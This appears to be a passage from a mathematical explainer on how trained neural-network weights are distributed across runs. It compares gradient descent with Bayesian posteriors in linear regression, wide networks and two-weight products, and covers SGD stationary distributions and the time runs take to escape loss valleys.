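The LeNet-5 Jacobian has 3.8 billion entries. Standard machine-learning software crashed when computing its singular values, and a slower routine needed hundreds of CPU-days. Belrose and Scherlis did not obtain the singular vectors, so they could not repeat the other experiments.

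For a network with $p$ weights, the full matrix has $p^2$ entries, and computing its determinant or singular values takes time proportional to $p^3$. Computing the matrix row by row needs less memory at once, but that memory grows with the number of training steps, and the computation must be repeated for all $p$ rows. For a network with 31 million weights, which is tiny for a language model, the matrix would take up nearly 4 petabytes at four bytes per entry. Finding its singular values would take over 100 million times as long as for LeNet-5.

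Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams found a way to avoid the matrix. They bound the log-determinant of each step from below by

$$\log|\det(I-\eta H)|\ \ge\ -\eta\,\mathrm{tr}(H)-\eta^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H^2),$$

and estimate the right side by multiplying $H$ by random vectors, in time proportional to $p$. They ran this on networks with up to 2 million weights. The bound is valid if $\eta\lambda<0.68$ for every curvature $\lambda$, but at the edge of stability the largest $\eta\lambda$ is about 2. There the true contribution of that direction is $\log|1-2|=0$, while the formula gives $-6$. Such errors accumulate over thousands of steps, and they are errors in a logarithm, so they multiply the density.

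The probability of an outcome depends on its whole basin of attraction. Even an accurate density at the end of one run does not give this probability, because the calculation follows a single path from one starting point. Repeating training from different random starting points estimates the probability without any Jacobian, but an outcome that occurs once in a million runs would take about a million runs to observe.

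## Models in which the final distribution can be computed

In a few simple models, algebra gives the final weights of every run, and so the whole distribution $\mu_T$. In linear regression, the simplest of these, $\mu_T$ equals the Bayesian posterior if all weights start with the same variance, but generally not otherwise. Infinitely wide networks train like linear models, but ordinary training does not give them the Bayesian posterior that takes their initialization distribution as the prior. A third model, the product of two weights, shows how the size of the starting weights affects what a network learns.

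### Linear regression with two weights and one example

Suppose a model has weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and its only training example requires $\theta_1+\theta_2=2$. The loss $\tfrac12(\theta_1+\theta_2-2)^2$ is zero everywhere on this line. The two components of its gradient are equal, so gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount. The sum moves to 2 and the difference $\theta_1-\theta_2$ keeps its starting value, so each run ends at the point on the line nearest its start. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi, 2020) restates the general result that gradient descent on a linear model converges to the solution closest to the initialization.

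If both weights start from independent standard Gaussians, $\mu_T$ is a Gaussian on the line, centred on $(1,1)$ with variance 1. The exact-fit posterior, which is the limit of guess and check as the permitted error shrinks to zero, is the same Gaussian. This is because the sum and difference of two independent standard Gaussians are independent, so conditioning on a sum of 2 does not change the distribution of the difference, and neither does gradient descent. Agreement over weights is a stronger result than agreement over functions.

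Now let $\theta_1$ start with variance 4 and $\theta_2$ with variance 1.

| Starting variances | Mean after gradient descent | Variance along the line | Posterior mean | Posterior variance along the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | $(1,1)$ | 1 | $(1,1)$ | 1 |
| 4 and 1 | $(1,1)$ | 2.5 | $(1.6,0.4)$ | 1.6 |

A run that starts at $(0,0)$ falls short of the target by 2. Gradient descent adds 1 to each weight, whatever their starting variances. Bayesian conditioning attributes more of the shortfall to the weight that was more uncertain beforehand, in the ratio 4 to 1, so it adds 1.6 and 0.4. For a data matrix $X$, targets $y$ and a starting covariance $\Sigma$, the end point of gradient descent is

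$$\theta_0+X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}(y-X\theta_0),$$

and a sample from the exact-fit posterior is

$$\theta_0+\Sigma X^\top(X\Sigma X^\top)^{-1}(y-X\theta_0).$$

*Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) gives a version of the second formula that allows for noise in the data. The two expressions are equal if $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. With unequal variances, they can still be equal for particular data. For instance, if the example had required $\theta_1=2$, both methods would have left $\theta_2$ unchanged.

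Rescaling the weights removes the mismatch. If $\theta_1=2\varphi_1$ and $\theta_2=\varphi_2$, both $\varphi$'s start as standard Gaussians. Gradient descent on the $\varphi$'s moves $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ in the ratio 4 to 1, and the final weights follow the posterior exactly. Unlike the posterior, the result of gradient descent depends on the choice of coordinates. Under Kaiming initialization, layers usually differ in variance, so the mismatch is not artificial.

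Matthews, Hron, Turner and Ghahramani described this way of producing posterior samples in "Sample-then-optimize posterior sampling for Bayesian linear models", a 2017 paper for the workshop Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference. The method draws a sample from the prior and then runs an optimizer starting from it. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) traces the idea to Papandreou and Yuille in 2010.

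When the data are noisy, training needs two further changes to produce a posterior sample. Suppose the target 2 contains Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the weights again start as standard Gaussians. Under the posterior, the sum $\theta_1+\theta_2$ then has mean 4/3 and variance 2/3, but plain gradient descent still drives it to exactly 2 in every run. The first change is to add fresh noise to the target in each run. The second is to add the penalty $\tfrac12\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ to the loss, which pulls the weights back towards their starting values $\theta_0$. With both changes, the minimizer of the loss has the right mean and variance. Ordinary training includes neither change, and weight decay, the usual penalty, pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards $\theta_0$.

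Linear regression leaves out most of what makes deep learning difficult. Its features, the quantities that the weights multiply, are fixed in advance. Its solutions form a single flat surface, so different training runs can't end in separate basins.

### Infinitely wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

A network with very wide hidden layers is close to a linear model whose features depend on the random initialization. The network's output at initialization, $f_0(x)$, is a sum of many small independent contributions, so by the central limit theorem $f_0$ becomes a Gaussian process as the width grows. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. This one has mean zero, so its distribution depends only on the covariance $K(x,x')$ between the outputs at two inputs.

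For small changes in the weights,

$$f(x,\theta)\approx f_0(x)+\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This approximation is linear in $\theta$, and the gradients at initialization serve as its features. A gradient step that corrects an error at $x'$ changes the output at $x$ in proportion to

$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x',\theta_0),$$

which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler named the neural tangent kernel in 2018. They showed that in the limit of infinite width this kernel is the same for every random start and stays constant during training. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that under a squared loss, with a small enough learning rate, the outputs of the real network and of its linear approximation converge to each other as the width grows.

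The end point then follows from the projection formula for linear regression, with gradients in place of inputs. Write $X$ for the set of training inputs and $y$ for the targets. The trained function is

$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+A\,(y-f_0(X)),\qquad A=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}.$$

Since $f_0$ is Gaussian, $f_\infty$ is too. Its mean is $Ay$ and its variance at $x$ is

$$K(x,x)+A\,K(X,X)A^\top-2A\,K(X,x).$$

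The covariance between two test inputs has the same form. In the exact-fit posterior, $B=K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}$ replaces $A$, so the mean is $By$ and the variance simplifies to $K(x,x)-B\,K(X,x)$. Bayesian inference thus extrapolates from the training inputs to $x$ using $K$, where training uses $\Theta$. Subtracting the posterior variance from the variance after training leaves $(A-B)K(X,X)(A-B)^\top$, which is never negative, so the output of a fully trained wide network varies between runs at least as much as it does under the posterior.

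One example is a network with one hidden layer of $n$ ReLU units and no biases, $f(x)=\sqrt{2/n}\,\sum_i v_i\max(w_i\cdot x,0)$, whose weights all start as standard Gaussians. It has one training example, an input $x_1$ of length 1 with target 1. The test input $x$ also has length 1 and is perpendicular to $x_1$. At infinite width, $K(x_1,x_1)=K(x,x)=1$ and $K(x,x_1)=1/\pi$, so the posterior for $f(x)$ has mean $1/\pi\approx0.32$ and variance 0.90.

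The tangent kernel $\Theta$ is the sum of the two layers' contributions. The output weights $v_i$ contribute exactly $K$. The hidden weights $w_i$ contribute 1 to $\Theta(x_1,x_1)$ but nothing to $\Theta(x,x_1)$, because their gradients point along the inputs, which are perpendicular. Half of the correction at $x_1$ therefore comes from changes to the hidden weights, which have no effect on the output at $x$. As a result, the mean at $x$ after training is only $1/(2\pi)\approx0.16$, half the posterior mean. The variance is 0.92, close to that of the posterior.

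All the weights in this example start with the same variance, which was enough for agreement in linear regression but isn't enough here because the features depend on the starting weights. In an ordinary linear model with standard Gaussian weights and the gradients as features, the initial function would have covariance $\Theta$, but the network's initial function has the smaller covariance $K$.

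Either of two changes to training gives a Bayesian result. The first is to freeze the hidden layers at their random values and train only the output layer, which Lee and colleagues describe as a case of sample-then-optimize. The tangent kernel of the output-layer weights is $K$, so $A=B$ and the trained functions are posterior samples. The drawback is that the hidden layers learn nothing.

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, instead train every layer but supply the missing variance. They draw a second, independent set of initial weights, set its output layer to zero, and call the result $\theta^*$. To the network they add the fixed random function

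$$\delta(x)=\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)\cdot\theta^*,$$

which has covariance $\Theta-K$ in the limit. The sum of the network and $\delta$ then starts with covariance $\Theta$, the same kernel that governs training, and a trained sum is an exact posterior sample.

| Training method in the example | Mean at $x$ | Variance at $x$ | Prior covariance for which this is the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
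| All layers | 0.16 | 0.92 | none |
| Output layer only | 0.32 | 0.90 | $K$ |
| All layers, with $\delta$ added | 0.16 | 1.95 | $\Theta$ |

The posterior that He and colleagues recover belongs to a different prior, with covariance $\Theta$ instead of $K$. Their method changes both the initial function and the trained one so that their distributions are a matching prior and posterior, but it doesn't make ordinary training Bayesian. In the example, it more than doubles the variance. Lee and colleagues note one exception, in which ordinary training already agrees with the posterior because $K$ and $\Theta$ are proportional. This happens when the activation function is the identity and there are no biases.

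*Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators* (Oliveira, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the agreement to search for the best input to a computationally demanding simulation. The algorithm reinitializes a network at every round, trains it on all the results so far, and chooses the next input as if the trained network were a posterior sample. The paper justifies this for very wide networks, for example when only the last layer is trained.

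### How closely real networks follow the wide limit

In the wide limit, no single weight moves appreciably. The distance between the initial and final weight vectors stays bounded as the width $n$ grows, while the length of the initial vector grows roughly in proportion to $n$ in a network with several hidden layers. Lee and colleagues measured the relative change in the weights of ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 handwritten digits. It was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ in the first and last layers and to $1/n$ in between. So each weight has almost the same distribution under $\mu_T$ as under $\mu_0$, even though the distribution over functions has changed completely.

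Across 100 trained networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, the mean and variance of the outputs followed the formulas closely throughout training, while the Gaussian-process posterior was similar but noticeably different. A residual network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on the whole of CIFAR-10, also stayed close to its linear approximation. The approximation error fell as width increased and rose with the number of training examples. The learning rates in these experiments were small enough for gradient flow to describe training well.

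The limit omits several features of ordinary training. With a squared loss, the curvature stays constant if the gradients do, so a network in this limit cannot show the rising sharpness that leads to the edge of stability. It also cannot move from one basin to another or adapt its hidden features to the data. With a cross-entropy loss, small deviations from the linear model can grow late in training as the outputs grow.

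### The product of two weights

Features can change in a model with only two weights. Let the output be $f=uv$ and the target 1, with loss $L=\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$. This is the loss that Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar used to study large learning rates. One can think of $u$ as a hidden feature and $v$ as the output weight that multiplies it. Under gradient flow,

$$\frac{du}{dt}=(1-uv)\,v,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=(1-uv)\,u.$$

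Multiply the first equation by $2u$ and the second by $2v$. The right sides become equal, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}(u^2-v^2)=0.$$

The difference $c=u^2-v^2$ is a conserved quantity: it keeps its starting value for the whole run. Adding the two original equations shows that $u+v$ grows or shrinks at the rate $1-uv$ times its own size, so it never changes sign. These two facts determine where a run ends. It must reach the curve $uv=1$ at the point with the right value of $c$, on the branch where $u+v$ has the right sign. Substituting $v=1/u$ gives

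$$u^2=\frac{c+\sqrt{c^2+4}}{2}.$$

A run from $(2,0)$ has $c=4$, so it ends with $u^2=2+\sqrt5$, near $(2.06,0.49)$. If both starting weights are small, $c$ is close to zero and the run ends near $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$. Runs that start with $u+v=0$ converge to the saddle point at the origin, but these starting points form a line, which has probability zero.

The conservation law comes from the rescaling symmetry between the two layers. Rescaling leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component along the path that rescalings trace out. The same argument shows that for each ReLU unit in a larger network, the sum of the squares of its incoming weights and bias, minus the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights, stays constant under gradient flow. A penalty such as weight decay would break the symmetry. Each run keeps its initial values of these quantities, so their distribution is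 the same under $\mu_T$ as under $\mu_0$. Reweighting $\mu_0$ by the likelihood to get a posterior generally changes that distribution.

In the product model, we can compare the distribution from gradient flow with the exact-fit posterior exactly. Each solution on the positive branch has the form $u=e^s$, $v=e^{-s}$, and $s=0$ is the balanced solution $(1,1)$. If both weights start as Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, gradient flow ends at the $s$ for which $\sinh(2s)=\sigma^2z$, where $z$ is the product of two independent standard Gaussians. The exact-fit posterior has density proportional to $\exp(-\cosh(2s)/\sigma^2)$. By symmetry, the negative branch has the same distribution, and each branch has probability one half under both distributions.

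| Standard deviation of the start | Median size of the larger weight after gradient flow | Median size under the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.002 | 1.034 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 3.3 |

With small starting weights, training concentrates more tightly around the balanced solutions than the posterior does, because the spread of $s$ is proportional to $\sigma^2$ under training and to $\sigma$ under the posterior. With large starting weights, the posterior is more concentrated, because training preserves a large imbalance while the posterior puts more probability on solutions near the origin, where the Gaussian density is highest. Every solution computes the same function, so the two distributions over functions are identical at every scale.

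Actual gradient descent conserves $u^2-v^2$ only approximately. One step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies it by exactly $1-\eta^2(uv-1)^2$. With small steps this factor is very close to 1, but larger steps gradually make the two weights more equal in size. Minibatch noise can also prevent exact conservation.

*Get rich quick* (2024) solves a larger version of the model, with a weight vector $w$ in place of $u$ and an output weight $a$. If the layers have learning rates $\eta_w$ and $\eta_a$, the conserved quantity is $\eta_wa^2-\eta_a\|w\|^2$. Changing the learning rate of one layer therefore changes which solutions the runs reach, even when the steps are infinitesimal. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) gives exact solutions for two-layer linear networks over the whole range of relative scales between the layers. They require uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and a particular kind of balance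 between the layers at initialization.

### Initialization scale and feature learning

Researchers call training lazy when the network behaves like its linear approximation at initialization until the end, and rich when its features change substantially. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argue that the cause of laziness is the scale of the model rather than its width as such. For a squared loss they derive the quantity

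$$\kappa=\|f_0-y\|\,\frac{\|D^2f_0\|}{\|Df_0\|^2},$$

where $Df_0$ and $D^2f_0$ are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If $\kappa$ is much smaller than 1, the error can fall a long way before the gradients change much, and training is lazy. In the product model, $\kappa=|uv-1|/(u^2+v^2)$. The tangent kernel is $u^2+v^2$, and the conservation law gives its final value as $\sqrt{c^2+4}$.

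| Start $(u,v)$ | $\kappa$ | End | Tangent kernel at the start | Tangent kernel at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(10,0)$ | 0.01 | $(10.00,0.10)$ | 100 | 100.02 |
| $(2,0)$ | 0.25 | $(2.06,0.49)$ | 4 | 4.47 |
| $(0.01,0.02)$ | 2,000 | $(1.00,1.00)$ | 0.0005 | 2.00 |
| $(10,10)$ | 0.50 | $(1.00,1.00)$ | 200 | 2.00 |

From $(10,0)$, a small change in $v$ is enough to fit the target, and the feature $u$ barely changes. From $(0.01,0.02)$, both weights must grow to about 1, so the final feature depends little on its initial value. Training from $(10,10)$ isn't lazy despite the large weights, because the initial output is 100 and training has to bring it down to the target. Large weights lead to lazy training only if the initial output is moderate. Chizat and colleagues keep it moderate by giving each unit a twin with the opposite output weight, or by subtracting the initial output from the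 network.

With a single product, the scale affects only the weights. In a model with several products and too few examples to determine them, it also affects the function. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out such a case completely. Their model makes the prediction $\sum_i\beta_ix_i$, with each coefficient written as $\beta_i=w_{+,i}^2-w_{-,i}^2$, and all the weights start at the same value $\alpha$. Since $w_+^2-w_-^2=(w_++w_-)(w_+-w_-)$, each coefficient is a product $uv$ with the start $(2\alpha,0)$. They proved that if gradient flow fits the data, it finds the solution that minimizes

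$$Q_\alpha(\beta)=\alpha^2\sum_i q\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha^2}\right),\qquad q(z)=2-\sqrt{4+z^2}+z\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac z2\right).$$

The function $q$ behaves like $z^2$ near zero and like $|z|\log|z|$ far from zero. When $\alpha$ is large, the runs therefore end at the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. When $\alpha$ is very small, they end at the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to be sparse (most of its coefficients are zero).

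Suppose the only training example requires $\beta_1+2\beta_2=2$. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is $(0.4,0.8)$, and the sparse one is $(0,1)$. Minimizing $Q_\alpha$ gives the following.

| Initial scale $\alpha$ | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 |

All four solutions fit the training example perfectly but make different predictions elsewhere. The difference is large when the true relationship is sparse. If only $r$ of the $d$ inputs matter, the small-scale solution generalizes from a number of examples proportional to $r\log d$, while the large-scale solution needs a number proportional to $d$. However, the small-scale limit is harder to reach. The guarantees of Woodworth and colleagues require an exponentially small $\alpha$ for the small-scale solution, but only a moderately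 large $\alpha$ for the large-scale one. Training from very small weights is also slow because it starts close to a saddle.

The initial scale also determines how much the initial randomness affects the learned function. If the two weights in each pair $w_{+,i}$, $w_{-,i}$ start equal but their shared value differs between pairs, the relative sizes of these values influence the solution in the large-scale limit but not in the small-scale limit. In the small-scale limit, all runs approach the same function if only one solution has the smallest sum of absolute values. This preference for sparse solutions depends on the architecture. Yun and colleagues proved that fully connected linear networks instead converge to the solution with the smallest sum of squares as the initial scale goes to zero.

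These models are linear predictors trained by gradient flow, so they omit nonlinear units, large steps and minibatch noise. Experiments on nonlinear networks also show an effect of scale. Chizat and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network to imitate another with three hidden units. In 100 dimensions, the test error rose with the size of the initial weights until it reached that of the linear approximation. On CIFAR-10, they scaled the output of two widened image classifiers by $10^7$ to force lazy training. VGG-11 then reached a test accuracy of 61.7%, compared with 89.7% under ordinary training, and a ResNet reached 56.7%, compared with 91.0%.

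Slow optimization explains part of this gap, because the lazy networks classified only 61% and 55% of the training images correctly. They also did worse than some older linear methods, which reached over 80% on test images, and worse than another group's specially designed linear approximation of a convolutional network, which reached 77.4%. Lazy training need not perform this poorly, but it doesn't account for the accuracy of the ordinary networks. Formulas for the distribution of infinitely wide networks may therefore be accurate for some trainable networks but inaccurate for the ones that practitioners prefer.

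Making a network wider leads to lazy training only under some scalings. A two-layer network becomes lazy as the number of hidden units $m$ grows if the sum over those units is multiplied by $1/\sqrt m$. With a factor of $1/m$, the units still move noticeably, and the limit is the mean-field theory of the distribution of neurons. For this limit, *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) extends Chizat and Bach's global-convergence theorem to more activation functions and to a single attention layer, the transformer component that combines information from different positions in a text. Like the original theorem, the result concerns one infinitely wide network and gives no distribution over runs. Petit and colleagues consider a general theory of convergence still out of reach for finite nonlinear networks started from arbitrary weights.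 Even with such a theory, computing $\mu_T$ would also require knowing which solution each start reaches.

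## What the randomness of minibatches adds

Because minibatches are chosen at random, two runs from the same starting weights can end at different weights. This noise spreads runs out within a valley of the loss. Over longer times it can also move them along the valley floor and, rarely, from one valley to another. At a fixed learning rate, the distribution of the weights often approaches a stationary distribution. Theorists understand this limit better than $\mu_T$, but real runs usually stop long before reaching it.

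### SGD as a Markov chain

At each step, SGD draws a batch and moves from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta g(\theta)$, where $g$ is the average gradient over the batch. If the batches are independent and the learning rate is fixed, the next weights depend only on the current weights and the new draw. This makes SGD a Markov chain. Write $P(\theta,B)$ for the probability that one step from $\theta$ lands in the set $B$. The distribution over runs then changes by

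$$\mu_{t+1}(B)=\int P(\theta,B)\,\mu_t(d\theta),$$

and a stationary distribution is one that this equation leaves unchanged. Most software shuffles the data once per epoch, so a batch depends on which examples the epoch has already used. In that case the process is a Markov chain from one epoch to the next.

Without noise, a run that starts at a point with zero gradient stays there, so all the probability sitting at any such point is a stationary distribution. If the noise can carry a run from any region to any other, training is usually ergodic, meaning that it has only one stationary distribution and a single very long run visits each region in proportion to its probability under that distribution.

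### The stationary variance in one valley

Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12h\theta^2$ and the batch gradient is $h\theta+\xi$, where the noise $\xi$ has mean zero and variance $s$ at every $\theta$. One step gives

$$\theta'=(1-\eta h)\theta-\eta\xi.$$

The noise is independent of $\theta$, so the variances add, and the new variance is $V'=(1-\eta h)^2V+\eta^2s$. At stationarity $V'=V$, hence $V\left[1-(1-\eta h)^2\right]=\eta^2s$. The bracket equals $\eta h(2-\eta h)$, so

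$$V=\frac{\eta s}{h(2-\eta h)}.$$

The formula holds only when $0<\eta h<2$, which is also the condition for gradient descent to be stable. Each step multiplies the effect of the starting point by $1-\eta h$, so the effect fades over a few multiples of $1/(\eta h)$ steps.

A physical system at temperature $\tau$ has the Boltzmann distribution, whose density is proportional to $\exp(-L/\tau)$. For the loss $\tfrac12h\theta^2$, this is a Gaussian with variance $\tau/h$. When $\eta h$ is small, $V$ is about $\eta s/(2h)$, so SGD with equal noise in all directions approximately matches a Boltzmann distribution with $\tau=\eta s/2$. If the noise variance is instead proportional to the curvature, $s=ch$, then $h$ cancels and $V$ is about $\eta c/2$ in every direction. No single temperature gives equal variances when the curvatures differ. The table uses a learning rate of 0.01.

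| Curvature | SGD variance, noise variance 1 | Boltzmann variance, $\tau=0.005$ | SGD variance, noise variance equal to curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00053 | 0.00050 | 0.0053 |
| 1 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |

If the noise has variance 1 in a direction with no curvature, the weight follows a random walk whose variance grows by 0.0001 per step without limit, so there is no stationary distribution. If the noise is instead proportional to curvature, it is zero in that direction and the weight keeps its starting value.

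Large steps also make the SGD distribution differ from the Boltzmann distribution. With noise variance 1, curvature 10 and a learning rate of 0.19, close to the stability limit of 0.2, the SGD variance is 0.19, twenty times the Boltzmann value of 0.0095.

### Langevin dynamics and posterior sampling

Langevin dynamics is an algorithm for sampling from the Boltzmann distribution. At every step, it follows the full gradient and adds Gaussian noise of variance $2\eta\tau$ to each weight. The user chooses the temperature $\tau$, which stays fixed as the learning rate $\eta$ goes to zero, whereas the temperature of SGD falls with the learning rate.

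The Bayesian posterior is a Boltzmann distribution with temperature $\tau=1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. Its density is proportional to $\exp(-NL)$, where $L$ is the average loss over those examples, with the prior included as a small penalty. In 2011, Welling and Teh proposed sampling the posterior by Langevin dynamics with minibatch gradients. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) showed that this method overestimates the posterior covariance at a fixed learning rate, because the minibatch noise adds to the noise that Langevin dynamics injects.

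Mandt and colleagues also asked whether ordinary SGD could sample the posterior using minibatch noise alone. They assume small steps, Gaussian noise with constant covariance, and a quadratic loss whose Hessian $A$ has only positive eigenvalues. Let $C$ be the covariance of the gradient of a single random example and $b$ the batch size. The stationary distribution is then a Gaussian whose covariance $\Sigma$ satisfies

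$$\Sigma A+A\Sigma=\frac{\eta}{b}\,C,$$

while the posterior has covariance $A^{-1}/N$. The best fixed learning rate for a model with $p$ weights, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the stationary distribution to the posterior, is $2bp/(N\,\mathrm{tr}\,C)$. For curvatures 10 and 1 with $C=A$, this gives a variance of $0.18/N$ in both directions. The posterior variances are $0.1/N$ and $1/N$, so SGD is nearly twice too wide in the steep direction and more than five times too narrow in the other.

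An exact match requires multiplying each gradient by the matrix $(2b/N)\,C^{-1}$. The resources needed to use the full matrix grow with the square of the number of weights, which rules it out for large networks. In tests on linear regression, the covariance of the SGD iterates closely matched the prediction. Linear regression has no competing basins, so these tests do not show how SGD distributes runs among basins.

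### Gradient noise in overparameterized networks

Under a squared loss, the gradient for example $i$ is $e_i\nabla f_i$, where $e_i$ is the error on that example and $f_i$ is the network's output. If the errors behave like random numbers unrelated to the inputs, averaging $e_i^2\nabla f_i\nabla f_i^\top$ gives roughly the error variance times the Hessian. This is why researchers often model the noise as proportional to curvature.

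In *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*, Gross, Raulf and Räth (2024) found that, for linear networks, the noise covariance becomes exactly proportional to the Hessian only with infinitely many examples. When the examples only slightly outnumber the weights, the covariance deviates noticeably from this proportionality. They connect the deviation to broken detailed balance, which means that the weights keep circulating around the minimum even after their distribution has stopped changing.

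The noise disappears at the solutions of an overparameterized linear network. Every $e_i$ is zero there, so each example's gradient is zero and SGD stays where it is. The same argument applies to any network that fits every target exactly. A point mass at any exact solution is then a stationary distribution, so we cannot tell from stationarity alone which solutions training finds. Noise persists if the network cannot fit the data, if augmentation keeps changing the examples in ways the network cannot fit, or if the labels receive fresh random errors at each step.

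Even away from the solutions, minibatch noise from $N$ fixed examples spans at most $N-1$ dimensions at any one point, because the $N$ deviations from the average gradient add up to zero. A network with 10,000 weights and 1,000 training examples therefore has noise in at most 999 of its 10,000 dimensions.

### The long-run distribution over several valleys

*What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) gives the most general result for losses with many valleys. It assumes that the loss tends to infinity far from the origin, that its gradient is Lipschitz, and that its critical points (points with zero gradient) form finitely many connected sets. The noise must have mean zero, tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and some variance in every direction at every point. The result also requires conditions on the noise far from the origin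 and on travel between critical sets. When the weights outnumber the examples, plain minibatch noise has no variance in some directions, so it does not meet these assumptions.

The theorem rests on the cost of moving against the gradient. For Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the cost of a path $\gamma$ through weight space is

$$\int\frac{\|\dot\gamma+\nabla L(\gamma)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\,dt.$$

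A path that follows gradient flow has $\dot\gamma=-\nabla L$ and zero action. The same path in reverse has $\dot\gamma=\nabla L$ and action $\int2\|\nabla L\|^2/\sigma^2\,dt$. This equals $2/\sigma^2$ times the total increase in loss, because the loss rises at the rate $\|\nabla L\|^2$. If the least action of any path between two critical sets is $B$, the probability of a direct transition is roughly $e^{-B/\eta}$.

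The energy $E_i$ of a critical set comes from these costs. Draw one arrow out of every other critical set so that following the arrows always leads to set $i$, and add up the costs of the arrows. The smallest possible total is $E_i$. Azizian and colleagues prove that, for small enough learning rates, the stationary probability near set $i$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{E_i+O(\varepsilon)}{\eta}\right),$$

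where $\varepsilon$ can be as small as desired. As the learning rate falls, nearly all the probability concentrates on the sets with the lowest energy. Saddles and maxima lose out, since each has exponentially less probability than some set of local minima.

Suppose a one-weight loss has a deep valley with minimum 0 and a shallow valley with minimum 0.1, separated by a ridge of height 1. If $\sigma^2=1$, the least action needed to leave the deep valley is 2, and the least needed to leave the shallow one is 1.8. Each valley's energy is the action needed to leave the other, so the deep valley has energy 1.8 and the shallow one has energy 2. The deep valley is therefore about $e^2\approx7.4$ times as probable at a learning rate of 0.1, and about $e^{20}\approx5\times10^8$ times as probable at 0.01. With equal Gaussian noise everywhere, the energy of valley $i$ is always $2L_i/\sigma^2$ plus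 a constant, where $L_i$ is its minimum loss, so the probabilities follow a Boltzmann distribution at temperature $\eta\sigma^2/2$.

If the noise variance in the shallow valley is halved, the effective barrier to leaving it becomes 3.6. The energies are then 3.6 for the deep valley and 2 for the shallow one. At a learning rate of 0.1, this favours the shallow valley by a factor of about $e^{16}$, or nine million. Runs therefore accumulate where the noise is too weak to carry them out, even if the loss there is higher.

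Something similar may happen in deep learning. Azizian and colleagues cite experiments by Mori and colleagues in which the noise variance grew in proportion to the loss. If the noise variance in a valley of curvature $h$ is $khL$ for some constant $k$, then in one dimension climbing from loss $L_0$ to a ridge at loss $L_1$ costs

$$\int_{L_0}^{L_1}\frac{2\,dL}{khL}=\frac{2}{kh}\log\frac{L_1}{L_0}.$$

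The effective barrier to leaving a valley is inversely proportional to the valley's curvature but depends on its depth only through a logarithm. With $k=1$ and a ridge at loss 1, the barrier is 0.92 for a valley with curvature 10 and minimum loss 0.01, and 4.6 for a valley with curvature 1 and minimum loss 0.1. Training therefore favours the flatter valley, although its minimum loss is ten times as high.

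For large networks, a theorem about exponents can leave out large factors in the probability. In a network with 1,000 weights, suppose two minima have equal loss, but one has curvature 1 in every direction and the other has curvature 2. Under equal Gaussian noise they have the same energy, but the Boltzmann distribution gives the flatter minimum about $2^{500}$ times as much probability because it occupies more volume. That factor does not change as the learning rate falls, so it eventually becomes negligible beside terms of the form $e^{1/\eta}$, but at a learning rate of 0.01 it would outweigh an energy difference of 3. The theorem also gives each connected set of minima a single energy, so it does not determine where on the set the runs are.

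### How long it takes to leave a valley

How long SGD takes to find the lowest valley depends on the same quantities. A follow-up paper, *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025), proves that the expected number of steps to reach a global minimum is about $e^{E/\eta}$, with matching upper and lower bounds on the exponent. $E$ depends on the starting point and on the worst trap a run may fall into. In the example with equal noise, a run that starts in the shallow valley needs about $e^{18}$ steps, or 66 million, at a learning rate of 0.1, and about $10^{78}$ steps at 0.01.

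Azizian and colleagues tested the formula on a function of two variables with three valleys. Runs started in the middle valley. The global minimum was on one side, and a trap deeper than the starting valley was on the other. Some runs went straight to the global minimum, but others fell into the trap first, and the time needed to escape it determined the average time to reach the global minimum. The team made 500 runs at each of several learning rates. A line with the predicted slope fitted the logarithm of the time against $1/\eta$ with an $R^2$ of 0.97, compared with 0.99 for the best-fitting line.

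If every local minimum of the loss is global, as theorists have proved for some networks under certain conditions, $E$ is zero and the time is less than exponential. A run can then reach low loss without crossing a high ridge, and runs differ in their position on the set of solutions.

### Drift along a connected set of minima

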